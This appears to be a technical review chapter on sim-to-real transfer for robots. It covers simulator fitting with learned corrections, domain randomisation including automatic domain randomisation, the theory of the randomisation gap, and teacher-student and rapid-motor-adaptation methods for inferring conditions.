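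Many robots have no torque sensors. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) developed a way to fit the simulator without them, for a robot that lifts, throws and drags objects. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that adds torques in the simulator, rewarding it when the simulated motion matches the real robot's recorded motion. They also wanted to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the simulated motors, which is a particular danger when the policy is rewarded for throwing as far as possible.

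Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) corrected both the simulated motion and the simulated sensor readings of the racing drone Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They first trained a policy in an uncorrected simulator and flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds, while external cameras tracked the drone's exact position. They then compared these flights with the simulator to get two sets of errors, or residuals, one for motion and one for sensor readings.

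The errors in motion were nearly the same each time the drone repeated a manoeuvre. The team corrected them by averaging the acceleration errors from the five most similar recorded moments. The errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were less predictable, because fast flight blurs the camera image and the estimate drifts. The team modelled these errors with Gaussian processes, statistical models that can generate many different error curves consistent with the recordings. In training, the simulated drone's estimate drifted in a different plausible way each time, so the policy could not rely on any one pattern of drift.

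After further training in the corrected simulator, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the effect of the corrections separately, but only in simulation. When they added realistic air flow or sensor errors, three alternative controllers that did not use the real data, including a policy trained with random variations in physics and sensing, could not complete one lap. Swift's policy succeeded in every setting. The alternatives improved with the same sensor-error data, but none completed the track reliably. Repeating the whole process with a second set of flights changed Swift's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

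Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the action before it entered the simulator. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to copy human movements such as kicks and jumps, then recorded the real robot's attempts. A second network, the delta action model, learned a correction Δa that made the simulator reproduce those attempts:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta a(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

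To train the network, the team set the simulated robot to a recorded state, applied the recorded action plus the network's correction, and rewarded the network when the next state matched the recording. They also penalised large corrections. If the real motors are too weak for a jump, for example, the network learns to reduce the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The team then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator, so that it learned to work within the robot's real limits. They removed the correction before running the policy on the robot, because the real motors already have this effect.

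Correcting all 23 of the G1 robot's joints would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, but recording overheated the motors of two robots, and both broke. The team therefore made 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the G1 hard to simulate. On the robot, the average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a celebration movement that was not in the correction's training data.

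### Parameters, corrections or a different robot

Two of these studies compared fitted parameters with learned corrections and reached opposite results. Gao and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real robot. After a one-second replay, the body position was wrong by 81 millimetres with no correction, 78 after system identification and 38 with the action correction. But Bjelonic and colleagues found that fitted parameters reproduced the swinging of ANYmal's legs better than a newer version of the actuator network, which had an offset of about 5 degrees in one joint. Both methods produced the same average walking speed on the robot.

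The choice of parameters probably explains much of the difference. Gao and colleagues fitted the body's mass, centre of mass and joint controller gains, but not friction or delay, which Bjelonic and colleagues fitted for every robot. A team whose replay error remains high should check for a missing delay or friction term before training a network. Fitting parameters takes less data than training a network, and an engineer can spot an absurd value.

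A learned correction is more useful when the remaining error has a consistent pattern but nobody can write down its cause. Gao and colleagues improved their policy by adding random noise to the actions, but a learned correction improved it more, because the real errors were concentrated in particular joints such as the ankles and knees. Where the correction is applied also matters. When they tried a model that corrected the simulator's next state directly, it overfitted the training data, and its small errors built up over longer replays.

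Changing the robot can remove an error that would be hard to model. Bjelonic and colleagues chose a low stiffness for the joint controllers, because stiff joints respond at high frequencies, and shaking a suspended robot that fast is often unsafe. Softer joints are easier to fit but follow their targets less exactly. They also ran the same software limit on joint angles in simulation and on the robot. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues' simulator copied the unusual rules of the drone's flight controller closely enough to predict individual motor commands within 1%.

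For robot arms, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend fast low-level controllers that can absorb disturbances before the policy has to react. They also report that policies that command joint speeds transfer well. A depth camera can replace a colour camera when the policy needs only distance, since depth images usually differ less between simulation and reality. These changes help every policy trained afterwards, but they may require new hardware or access to firmware that the manufacturer doesn't provide.

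The robot's settings must stay the same after the fit. Bjelonic and colleagues found that a motor feature that compensates for friction also made the joint behave as if it had extra inertia. If someone later switches this feature off, the simulator no longer matches the robot, even though no part has changed.

### Humanoids, arms and hands in 2025 and 2026

In many humanoid projects, engineers now adapt a recorded human motion to the robot's body, train a policy in simulation to follow it, and then deploy the policy. They can use real robot data before training, as in the parameter fit by Bjelonic and colleagues, or after training, as in *ASAP*. The parameter fit has also worked on the Fourier GR-1 humanoid and on two robot hands.

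Some teams choose the robot's movements so that each recording provides more information. If a robot never carries a load or changes speed, for instance, its recordings contain little information about its mass. SPI-Active, a 2025 method for legged robots included in the lecture that Liu summarised, collects data with whichever policy maximises the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a recording can determine the unknown parameters. Other teams repeat the fit after each round of real tests, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as a recent trend.

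For manipulation, the simulator must match the objects as well as the robot, which is mostly unnecessary for walking on flat ground. Some pipelines build a simulated scene from photographs or video shortly before the robot starts work. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that current methods can recover the shape and appearance of objects well but are worse at recovering how their parts move. For example, a photograph of a closed drawer doesn't show how far it opens or how stiff its runners are, so the robot has to pull the drawer to find out, or the engineers have to guess.

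Some projects don't fit their simulator to the robot. *FetchMan*, for example, used no real-world data. Fitting is most worthwhile for fast or forceful movements, where small errors in timing and torque have large effects, and for robots that fail the same way on every attempt.

### What the recordings don't contain

A fit can correct only the errors that appear in its recordings. In Bjelonic and colleagues' running tests, the simulated ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second, but the real one peaked near 3 because its battery could supply at most 32 amperes. The simulator had been fitted to 20 seconds of data recorded with the legs swinging in the air, which is unlikely to draw enough current to reveal that limit. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a battery model to their drone simulator, with coefficients fitted to flight logs.

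Learned corrections can be less reliable than fitted parameters in situations their data doesn't cover, because no physical law constrains their output. Hwangbo and colleagues' actuator network was about 30% less accurate on movements produced by the trained policies than on recordings like its training data, even though this was still ordinary operation, with the motors powered and the controllers running. Swift's motion correction always averages the five closest recorded moments, however little they resemble the present one. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train Swift to recover from crashes, and eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone.

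An emergency stop resembles the training data even less than these cases do. Suppose a robot's motors respond to a position error with 50 newton-metres per radian, the stiffness of Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal. Someone presses the emergency stop, the power drops and a leg sags 0.2 radians below its target. In the training recordings, an error of that size came with about 10 newton-metres of torque pushing the leg back, so the actuator network predicts the same torque here. The real motor produces none. The simulated robot therefore keeps standing when the real one would collapse, and a policy trained in this simulation learns that emergency stops are harmless. To prevent this, the simulator must bypass the network during a stop and apply the torques of an unpowered or braked joint.

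A stop that does appear in the recordings can distort the fit if nobody labels it. Suppose a joint in a 20-second log stays within 0.01 radians of its simulated counterpart for 19 seconds. For the remaining second, a protective stop holds the real joint still while the simulated one moves on, leaving them 0.5 radians apart. Because the formula squares the differences, that one second accounts for more than 99% of the replay error. To reduce that error, the search will tend to make the simulated joint sluggish, perhaps with too much friction, which spoils the fit for normal movement. Engineers should use the robot's fault codes to find stops and remove them from the data for the main fit.

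Engineers should keep the removed segments for a separate fit because, according to Ye and colleagues, recordings of failures and recoveries are still scarce in robot datasets. If the logs contain too few stops, a team can record its own by pressing the stop button while an arm moves slowly, in several poses and with different loads. The recordings give the time from the button press to the loss of torque, the time the brakes take to close and the distance the arm sags. Engineers can fit these values with the same replay procedure and check them on a held-out pose or load. For example, a brake model fitted only with an empty gripper may underestimate how far the arm drops with a heavy load.

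## Randomising what cannot be measured

Fitting a simulator cannot determine how slippery the next floor will be, how much weight a customer will load onto the robot or how late a command will arrive over a busy network. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulated worlds, each with different values for these unknowns. A policy that works in all of these worlds has a good chance of working in the real one, as long as the real one resembles them.

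### The objective and one round of training

Engineers first list the uncertain quantities, or parameters, μ. They then choose a distribution ρ from which the simulator draws their values. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, wrote the objective as an average inside an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]\Big]$$

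Here τ is one episode of T steps. The inner average is the return that the policy π can expect in a single simulated world, and the outer average runs over the worlds. With PPO, one round of training goes as follows:

1. At each reset, the simulator draws new parameters for that copy of the robot. One copy may get a slippery floor and a 5 kg load, and the next a rough floor and no load.
2. All the copies run the same policy, which doesn't receive the parameters. Mass and friction usually stay the same throughout an episode, while sensor noise changes at every step and pushes arrive at intervals.
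3. The critic evaluates the states that the copies reach. Engineers can give it the true parameters, as Peng and colleagues did.
4. PPO then updates the policy. Its batch of experience mixes thousands of worlds, so an action that helps on one floor but causes falls on most others becomes less likely.

*SSR* (2026) used the settings below for a humanoid that crosses difficult terrain using a depth camera. The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a surface can resist, divided by the force pressing on it.

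| Parameter | Range | Usual reason for varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.25 | Different floor materials |
| Mass added to the body | −2 to 12.5 kg | Loads and errors in the robot's computer model |
| Body's centre of mass | Shifted by up to 10 cm | Loads that sit off-centre |
| Mass of each link | 90% to 110% of normal | Errors in the computer model |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% of normal | Motors that deliver too little or too much torque |
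| Gains of the joint controllers | 90% to 110% of normal | Joints that respond more softly or stiffly than expected |
| Action delay | 0 to 2 control steps | Computing and transmission time |
| Random push | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 seconds | Bumps and stumbles |
| Camera position and angle | Off by up to 1 cm and 1° | Imprecise mounting |
| Depth readings where the robot blocks its own view | Random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm | Unreliable pixels |

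The push is a velocity because the simulator suddenly changes how fast the robot's body is moving. No simulated hand touches the robot.

The most useful parameter to randomise depends on the task. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) found that varying motor torque was particularly useful for a two-legged robot climbing half-metre steps, because the knee motor reaches its limit on steps that high. It also delayed torque commands by up to 3 milliseconds and the robot's terrain map by up to 100 milliseconds, because processing images takes much longer than sending a command.

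### From random pictures to a robot hand

The early experiments varied what a camera sees. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table, using only simulated images that they did not try to make realistic. Every image had random colours and patterns, random lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten other objects as distractors. On real webcam images, the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot that relied on it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 different patterns.

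This network only located objects, and conventional planning software moved the arm. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics, training a policy to push a puck across a table to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction coefficient, from 0.1 to 5. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and its arm moved visibly differently from the real one.

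| Training | Success on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, with the last eight states and actions as input | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, with a recurrent network | 89% | 28 |

A recurrent network carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The policies in the first two rows differ only in randomisation, so comparing them shows its effect most clearly.

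The team also retrained the recurrent policy, leaving out one kind of variation each time. Success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Fixing the time between actions caused a large drop even though the full version added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step. Each policy had only 12 to 28 trials, so the exact order is uncertain, but the two largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

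In 2018 OpenAI moved on to a harder machine, a five-fingered hand that had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, counted how many turns it completed in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand:

| Training | Median turns in a row |
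|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Without variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| Without added effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

The "added effects" were things the physics engine lacked and the team wrote in by hand: slack in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, small random forces on the block, and lost tracking markers. Engineers had noticed that the real motion-capture system sometimes lost sight of a marker for a moment, so they programmed the simulator to freeze one occasionally, at random. The experiment removed all the added effects at once, so it didn't measure how much the frozen markers contributed.

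Even the full version did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was the maximum of 50. With every randomisation switched on, the simulated hand needed about 100 years of simulated experience (50 hours of computing) to learn the task, compared with about 3 years (1.5 hours) without randomisation.

### Automatic domain randomisation

Choosing all those ranges by hand took the OpenAI team months of trial and error. For their next project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the training process set the ranges. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation or ADR, widens a range only when the policy can handle its edge:

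1. Training begins in a single simulated world, with parameter values from calibration. Every range has a width of zero.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter at random, and either the upper or the lower end of its range. It sets the parameter to exactly that value, draws all the others from their current ranges and runs the policy for an episode.
3. It records how many goals the policy reached. Once it has 240 results for that end of the range, it takes their average.
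4. If the average is 20 or more, the algorithm moves that end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, the end moves back inwards. Anything between leaves the range alone.
5. The algorithm clears those 240 results and continues. About half of all episodes test an edge in this way, and the rest draw every parameter from the current ranges. Both kinds provide training data for the policy.

To vary the friction of the robot's fingers, for example, the simulator multiplies its normal value by e^λ, where λ starts at 0 and changes in steps of 0.02. Each successful test at the upper end raises the maximum friction by about 2%, so doubling it takes 35 successful tests, or at least 8,400 episodes at that end alone. By the end of training, the ranges were far wider than most engineers would choose. Gravity, for instance, varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

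The team tested each policy on the real hand by giving it a solved cube and a fixed sequence of moves to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. Ordinary software chose the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. Half the sequence required 15 quarter-turns of a face, and the full sequence required 26, the most that any cube can need.

| Policy | Average moves completed | Reached half | Reached the end |
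|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months, larger scale | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras alone tracking the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

A "move" here is either a face turn or a flip of the whole cube. In all but the last row, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. Each policy had ten trials, so the 20% success rate for a full solution is two successes.

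The policies with the widest ranges also trained for longest, so the table does not prove that the wide ranges made them better. The easier block task offers a fairer comparison, because a policy with hand-set ranges and a policy with ADR trained for the same time with the same settings. On the real hand, the hand-set policy averaged 2.7 turns and the ADR policy averaged 13.3. The hand-set policy had been slightly ahead in simulation, with 42.5 turns against 40.5, so choosing by simulated score would have meant picking the policy that did worse on the real hand.

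Akkaya and colleagues also reran the successful 2018 block policy. It averaged 4 turns, down from 18.8, presumably because the team had modified the hand and its surroundings in the year since, and randomisation had not made the policy robust to those changes.

### Choosing the ranges

Most projects still set their ranges by hand, and the ranges differ quite a lot even between similar robots. The next table compares the ranges in *SSR* with those for two other humanoids, from the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) and *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), and for a two-legged robot on wheels from *CTBC* (2025).

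| Project | Ground friction | Delay | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SSR* | 0.2 to 1.25 | 0 to 2 steps | Up to 0.4 m/s every 12 s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0 to 2 steps | Up to 0.5 m/s every 1 to 3 s |
| *From Experts to a Generalist* | 0.5 to 1.25 | 20 to 40 ms | 0.5 m/s every 10 s |
| *CTBC* | 0.2 to 1.6 | 0 to 20 ms | 1 m/s every 8 s |

Some of the differences have good reasons. *CTBC* uses a wide friction range both to cover many surfaces and to make up for the simulator's simplified contact physics. Others probably reflect habit. *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) uses a friction range of 0.3 to 0.8, while *ODYSSEY* (2025) uses 0.4 to 2.0 for a four-legged robot with an arm. None of these ranges includes wet ice, whose friction coefficient is often below 0.1. An engineer who copies a range from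 a paper should check it against the floors where the robot will work.

Real data can supply the middle of a range, its width or both. *GOTT* (2026), a project on robot hands, measured the stiffness and damping of each hand's joints by system identification, then varied the stiffness from half to twice the measured value. If the measurements are good enough, engineers can use them without a range, as in the walking policies of Bjelonic and colleagues. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) used experience from the real robot to adapt the distribution of simulator parameters, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses fitting that distribution to existing recordings.

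A curriculum such as ADR starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) similarly makes the distribution as broad as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough. The gradual start itself seems to help. Akkaya and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch with ranges fixed at one of four widths, taken from earlier ADR policies. All four learned more slowly than a policy trained with ADR, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. However, a curriculum widens a range as far as the policy can cope, whether or not real conditions ever vary that much.

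An adversary looks for disturbances that hurt. In the usual version, a second network learns to make the policy fail while the policy learns to withstand it. Akkaya and colleagues tried this and found something simpler that worked better. At the start of each episode, they created a network with random weights, which never learned anything, and mixed its commands with those of the policy:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

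With α = 0.1, for example, a tenth of each command comes from the random network. Its interference follows a consistent pattern within an episode, as a real fault might, because the network reacts to the positions of the fingers and the cube. The pattern changes completely in the next episode. Similar networks applied forces to the pieces of the cube. The team suggests that random networks beat trained ones because they produce more varied disturbances, but it compared the two only by how well policies transferred from one simulation to another.

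Engineers can also ask a language model to draft parameter ranges from a description of the robot and its task. The draft is based on text rather than measurements of that robot, so it needs the same checks as a colleague's guess. One quick check is to set each parameter to the ends of its range and see whether the task is still physically possible.

Some parameters change together, so choosing a range for each is not enough, whatever the method. A weak battery weakens every motor at once. Suppose a simulator draws the strength of each of 12 motors separately, between 80% and 120% of normal. The chance that all 12 fall below 90% is then 0.25¹², or about one in 17 million, so training will almost never include a weak battery. If the simulator instead draws one number for all the motors, they all fall below 90% in a quarter of the episodes. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar problem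 in simulated ground, where simple random noise represents debris and changing friction but lacks their patterns in space and time.

### What a range that is too wide costs

A policy that must suit every world may not be very good in any of them. Imagine a wheeled robot that has to choose its speed before a corner with a radius of 1 metre. It slides off if it goes faster than

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu_f\, g\, R}$$

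where μ_f is the friction coefficient, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and R is the radius. On a slippery floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is 1.4 metres per second. On a good floor with a coefficient of 0.8, it is 2.8. The reward equals the speed if the robot gets round the corner, and −10 if it slides off. In training, half of the floors are slippery.

| Chosen speed | Reward on slippery floor | Reward on good floor | Average |
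|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 m/s | −10 | 2.8 | −3.6 |

Training therefore produces a robot that takes every corner at 1.4 metres per second. If the building has only good floors, the wide range of friction coefficients has made the robot slower than necessary. Had the engineers measured the floors and trained with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, it would have learned to corner at 2.4 metres per second.

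In the same example, if fewer than about 11% of the training floors are slippery, the faster speed scores higher on average, and the robot learns to use it even though it crashes on every slippery floor. Including a rare condition in training therefore does not guarantee that the policy will account for it. Engineers have to make the condition frequent enough, or penalise failure heavily enough, to change the best action.

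Both problems shrink if the robot can find out which floor it is on. Suppose it can brake briefly before the corner, which lowers its reward by 0.1, and sense how well the wheels grip. It can then pick the right speed each time, for an average reward of 2.0. To do this, it needs a memory of what happened when it braked.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much wide randomisation ranges reduce performance. In the 1995 tests on the Khepera robot, simulating twice the measured noise gave worse results than simulating the measured amount. The drone policy that Kaufmann and colleagues trained with randomisation couldn't finish a lap in their most realistic simulations. The Rubik's cube hand, however, improved as its ranges grew. Its policy had a memory, a gradual curriculum and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and few projects have all three. Wide ranges are likely to reduce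 performance more for a team with a small network and a day of computing.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked how much a policy from randomised training can lose compared with the best possible policy for the real world. They define the loss as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

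where V is the expected return from the starting state, V* belongs to the best policy and V^π to the trained one. Unlike the performance gap, this loss is large for a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and reality.

Suppose there are M possible simulators, an episode lasts H steps and each step earns a reward of at most 1. The worst possible loss is then H. Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy for the randomised simulators loses at most

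$$O\big(D\sqrt{M^{3} H \log (MH)}\big)$$

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor" and D is the time the robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other if it takes the best route. Since the loss grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows even more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of H.

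The core of the proof compares the randomised policy with one that spends its first steps testing which simulator it is in and then behaves ideally, losing at most some amount C in any simulator. The randomised policy has the best average return by definition, so its average loss is also at most C, and its total loss over all M simulators is at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, can't exceed M × C.

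This argument applies only to a policy with memory, because a policy that receives only the current observation can't use the results of its earlier tests. On OpenAI's block task, the recurrent policy managed a median of 13 turns, while two versions without memory in the policy managed 3.5 and 3. Andrychowicz and colleagues could also tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average by reading the recurrent network's memory after five seconds of handling, although nobody had trained the network to store this. Engineers can also train for this ability directly, with a teacher policy that is given the parameters and a student policy that has to infer them.

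The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- One of the simulators matches reality exactly. For continuous ranges, the policy must perform similarly in simulators close to the real world, and training must draw such simulators with some probability.
- The robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time. Without this, the loss can grow in proportion to H.
- Training finds the policy with the best possible average, which no real algorithm can promise.

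Even where the assumptions hold, the formula describes how the loss grows but cannot predict a particular robot's results. With 100 simulators, a D of 10 steps and a constant factor of 1, it gives a loss below the worst possible only after about 2.6 billion steps, which is an episode of about 20 months at 50 steps a second.

For continuous ranges, part of the limit is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, so excessively wide ranges increase that part. If engineers double the ranges of ten independent, uniformly drawn parameters, the probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

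The theorem assumes that the robot can reach every state, so it doesn't cover a fall that breaks the robot's leg, after which no policy can get it walking again. An emergency stop could satisfy the assumption if staff always restart the robot within a reasonable time, but one of the simulators would also have to include the stop.

### Events without a parameter

Randomisation changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but doesn't add new equations. Engineers could draw a billion combinations of friction, mass, delay and motor strength from the *SSR* table, and none would include a person who presses a stop button, an operator who takes the controls or a hand that lifts the robot off the floor. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm, ADR, has this limit when they write about effects missing from the simulator: "Since they are not modeled, ADR cannot randomize them."

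The clearest measurement comes from the 2017 image experiment, in which Tobin and colleagues trained one version of their network without distractors while still varying colours, patterns, lights and cameras. With a single object on the table, its average error was 1.5 cm, close to the full version's 1.3 cm. With other objects present, its error rose to 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full version, so varying appearance alone had not prepared the network for additional objects.

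The OpenAI hand had the same problem with physical details. The real hand had screw holes that the simulated one lacked, and the policy sometimes got stuck when an object's edge caught in one. The team also tried a ball, but the hand rarely managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suspected this was because they hadn't randomised anything related to rolling, or because a ball was more sensitive to details such as the screw holes.

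To simulate an emergency stop, an engineer has to write a rule that cuts the torque at a chosen moment, and decide what the brakes, sensors and policy do until the torque returns. Extending the motor-strength range in the table down to zero would not be enough, because the simulator usually draws that value at a reset and keeps it for the whole episode. The policy would practise with a robot whose motors never worked, whereas in a real emergency stop they fail in the middle of a stride. Once the rule exists, randomisation can vary when the stop comes and how long it lasts.

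### How far broad variation reaches

Systems trained in varied simulations sometimes handle conditions that the simulator left out. Peng and colleagues trained a policy to push a puck, then stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. The policy succeeded in 91% of trials with the packet and 89% without it. Tobin and colleagues used only geometric shapes as distractors in training, but their robot still found a tin of Spam among groceries and picked it up in 9 of 10 attempts.

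While a real robot hand worked on a Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each condition, but they didn't count successes, so we don't know how much worse it did than usual.

They did measure the effect of a fault in simulation, running 10,000 trials in which a random joint stopped moving partway through. Their randomisations had not included this fault. The failure rate jumped straight after the break, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Abrupt changes to the physical parameters also caused a burst of failures. The new values came from the training ranges, but the policy had not been trained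 on sudden switches between values.

Most of the disturbances that these policies survived resemble something in their training. The crisps mainly changed the puck's friction, which had already varied fiftyfold in training. A glove also changes friction, a prod resembles the random forces applied to the cube, and tied fingers resemble joints with a reduced range. The blanket is harder to explain this way, so it is the best evidence of more general robustness, but it was a single demonstration without measurements. The broken joint shows that memory can help a policy handle a new fault if the robot has enough time to adapt. A hand may have several seconds, but a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride may fall in less than one.

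Being lifted differs from being pushed in how long the force lasts and how the robot should respond. A push that changes the velocity of a 35 kg humanoid by 0.4 metres per second is equivalent to a force of 140 newtons for a tenth of a second, after which the robot can recover by stepping. Holding the same robot in the air takes about 343 newtons for as long as the lift lasts. A policy trained on thousands of pushes has learned to step, which does not help when the robot is off the ground.

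Engineers can test which events are similar enough by programming each one into a test simulator, leaving it out of training and seeing how the policy performs. If the policy does well when the event's timing and duration vary, they can work on other events. If it fails, widening the friction range is unlikely to help, and the event itself belongs in the training.

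## Training a policy to infer the conditions it is in

A policy that can't infer which conditions it is in has to respond to all of them the same way, like the wheeled robot that took every corner slowly. Likewise, if any knee of a four-legged robot may lock or lose power, a single gait that survived every such fault would have to keep weight off all four knees, even when they worked. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests conditions from a healthy trot to the failure of both hind legs, when the robot has to drag its body along, and no single gait suits both. A policy that can infer its condition from its recent motion can trot normally and change its gait only when a knee fails.

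### What recent motion reveals

Consider an invented knee whose motor controller produces 50 newton-metres of torque for each radian between the target angle and the actual one. Standing takes 10 newton-metres, so the knee settles 0.2 radians short of its target. If the motor drops to half strength, the knee sinks until the difference is 0.4 radians. A load that doubles the weight on the leg has the same effect, so one reading cannot separate the two causes. A whole stride can:

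| Condition | Knee carrying weight | Same knee swinging in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Settles 0.2 radians short | Follows its target |
| Double load | Settles 0.4 radians short | Follows its target |
| Motor at half strength | Settles 0.4 radians short | Accelerates half as fast |
| No power | Folds | Swings freely |
| Locked | Doesn't move | Doesn't move |

A robot's sensor readings can reveal a slippery floor, because a foot that should be still slides. Engineers train a network to estimate friction and other conditions from a short record of commands and sensor readings, instead of writing rules by hand. They train it in simulation, where the true values are known.

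### Teacher and student

That right answer is privileged information, which the simulator has and the robot lacks. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used it to train a controller that walks the ANYmal robot without cameras:

1. Engineers train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning. It receives the usual sensor readings plus 71 privileged numbers, such as the height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. To prepare for failing knees, they could add the remaining strength of each joint.
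2. Part of the teacher compresses the privileged numbers into a summary of 64 numbers. The rest of the teacher uses this summary and the sensor readings to choose an action.
3. A second network, the student, receives no privileged information. Instead, it gets the sensor readings from the last two seconds.
4. The student controls the simulated robot. In every state it reaches, the teacher computes its own action and summary, and training adjusts the student to match both.
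5. Engineers run the student on the real robot without the teacher.

The error that training reduces in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a}_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar{l}_t - l_t)^2$$

where a is the action, l is the summary and a bar marks the teacher's version. The student has to do the driving because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never reach, and it needs to learn what to do there.

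Lee and colleagues also trained a student by reward alone, without a teacher. It could not walk on a slope or get over a step, but the same network trained with a teacher could. A teacher corrects every action, whereas a reward gives much less guidance about what to do differently. Memory also helped the student stay on course. When a sideways force of 50 newtons acted on the simulated robot for five seconds, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one with a single reading.

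The controller ran two ANYmal robots without a failure through four hour-long missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. With it, ANYmal walked over moss at 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a conventional controller. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, although the controller had never been trained with one.

### Rapid motor adaptation

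Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, split the task between two networks that run at different speeds. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. The base policy chooses the actions, and the adaptation module estimates the conditions:

| | Base policy | Adaptation module |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Current state (30 numbers), previous action (12) and summary of the conditions (8) | States and actions from the last 50 steps, or half a second |
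| Output | Target angles for 12 joints | An estimate of the summary |
| Training | Reinforcement learning, 1.2 billion steps | Matching the true summary, 80 million steps |
| Rate on the robot | 100 times a second | 10 times a second |

In the first phase of training, an encoder μ compresses 17 privileged numbers e into the summary z, and the base policy π uses z to choose an action. The privileged numbers describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local ground height. In the second phase, the adaptation module φ learns to estimate z from past states x and actions a:

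$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

On the robot, the estimate ẑ replaces z. The base policy uses the latest estimate until a new one arrives, so the slower adaptation module doesn't delay the robot's actions. The module learns only to estimate z, and the base policy chooses the actions, whereas Lee and colleagues' student also learns to choose actions.

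In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for a fixed policy trained on the same range of conditions and 76.2% for a policy given the true conditions. Estimating the 17 physical parameters directly succeeded in only 56.5%, which was worse than not adapting at all. Different physical causes can produce the same motion, as when a delay looks like friction, and a policy doesn't need to distinguish causes that call for the same response.

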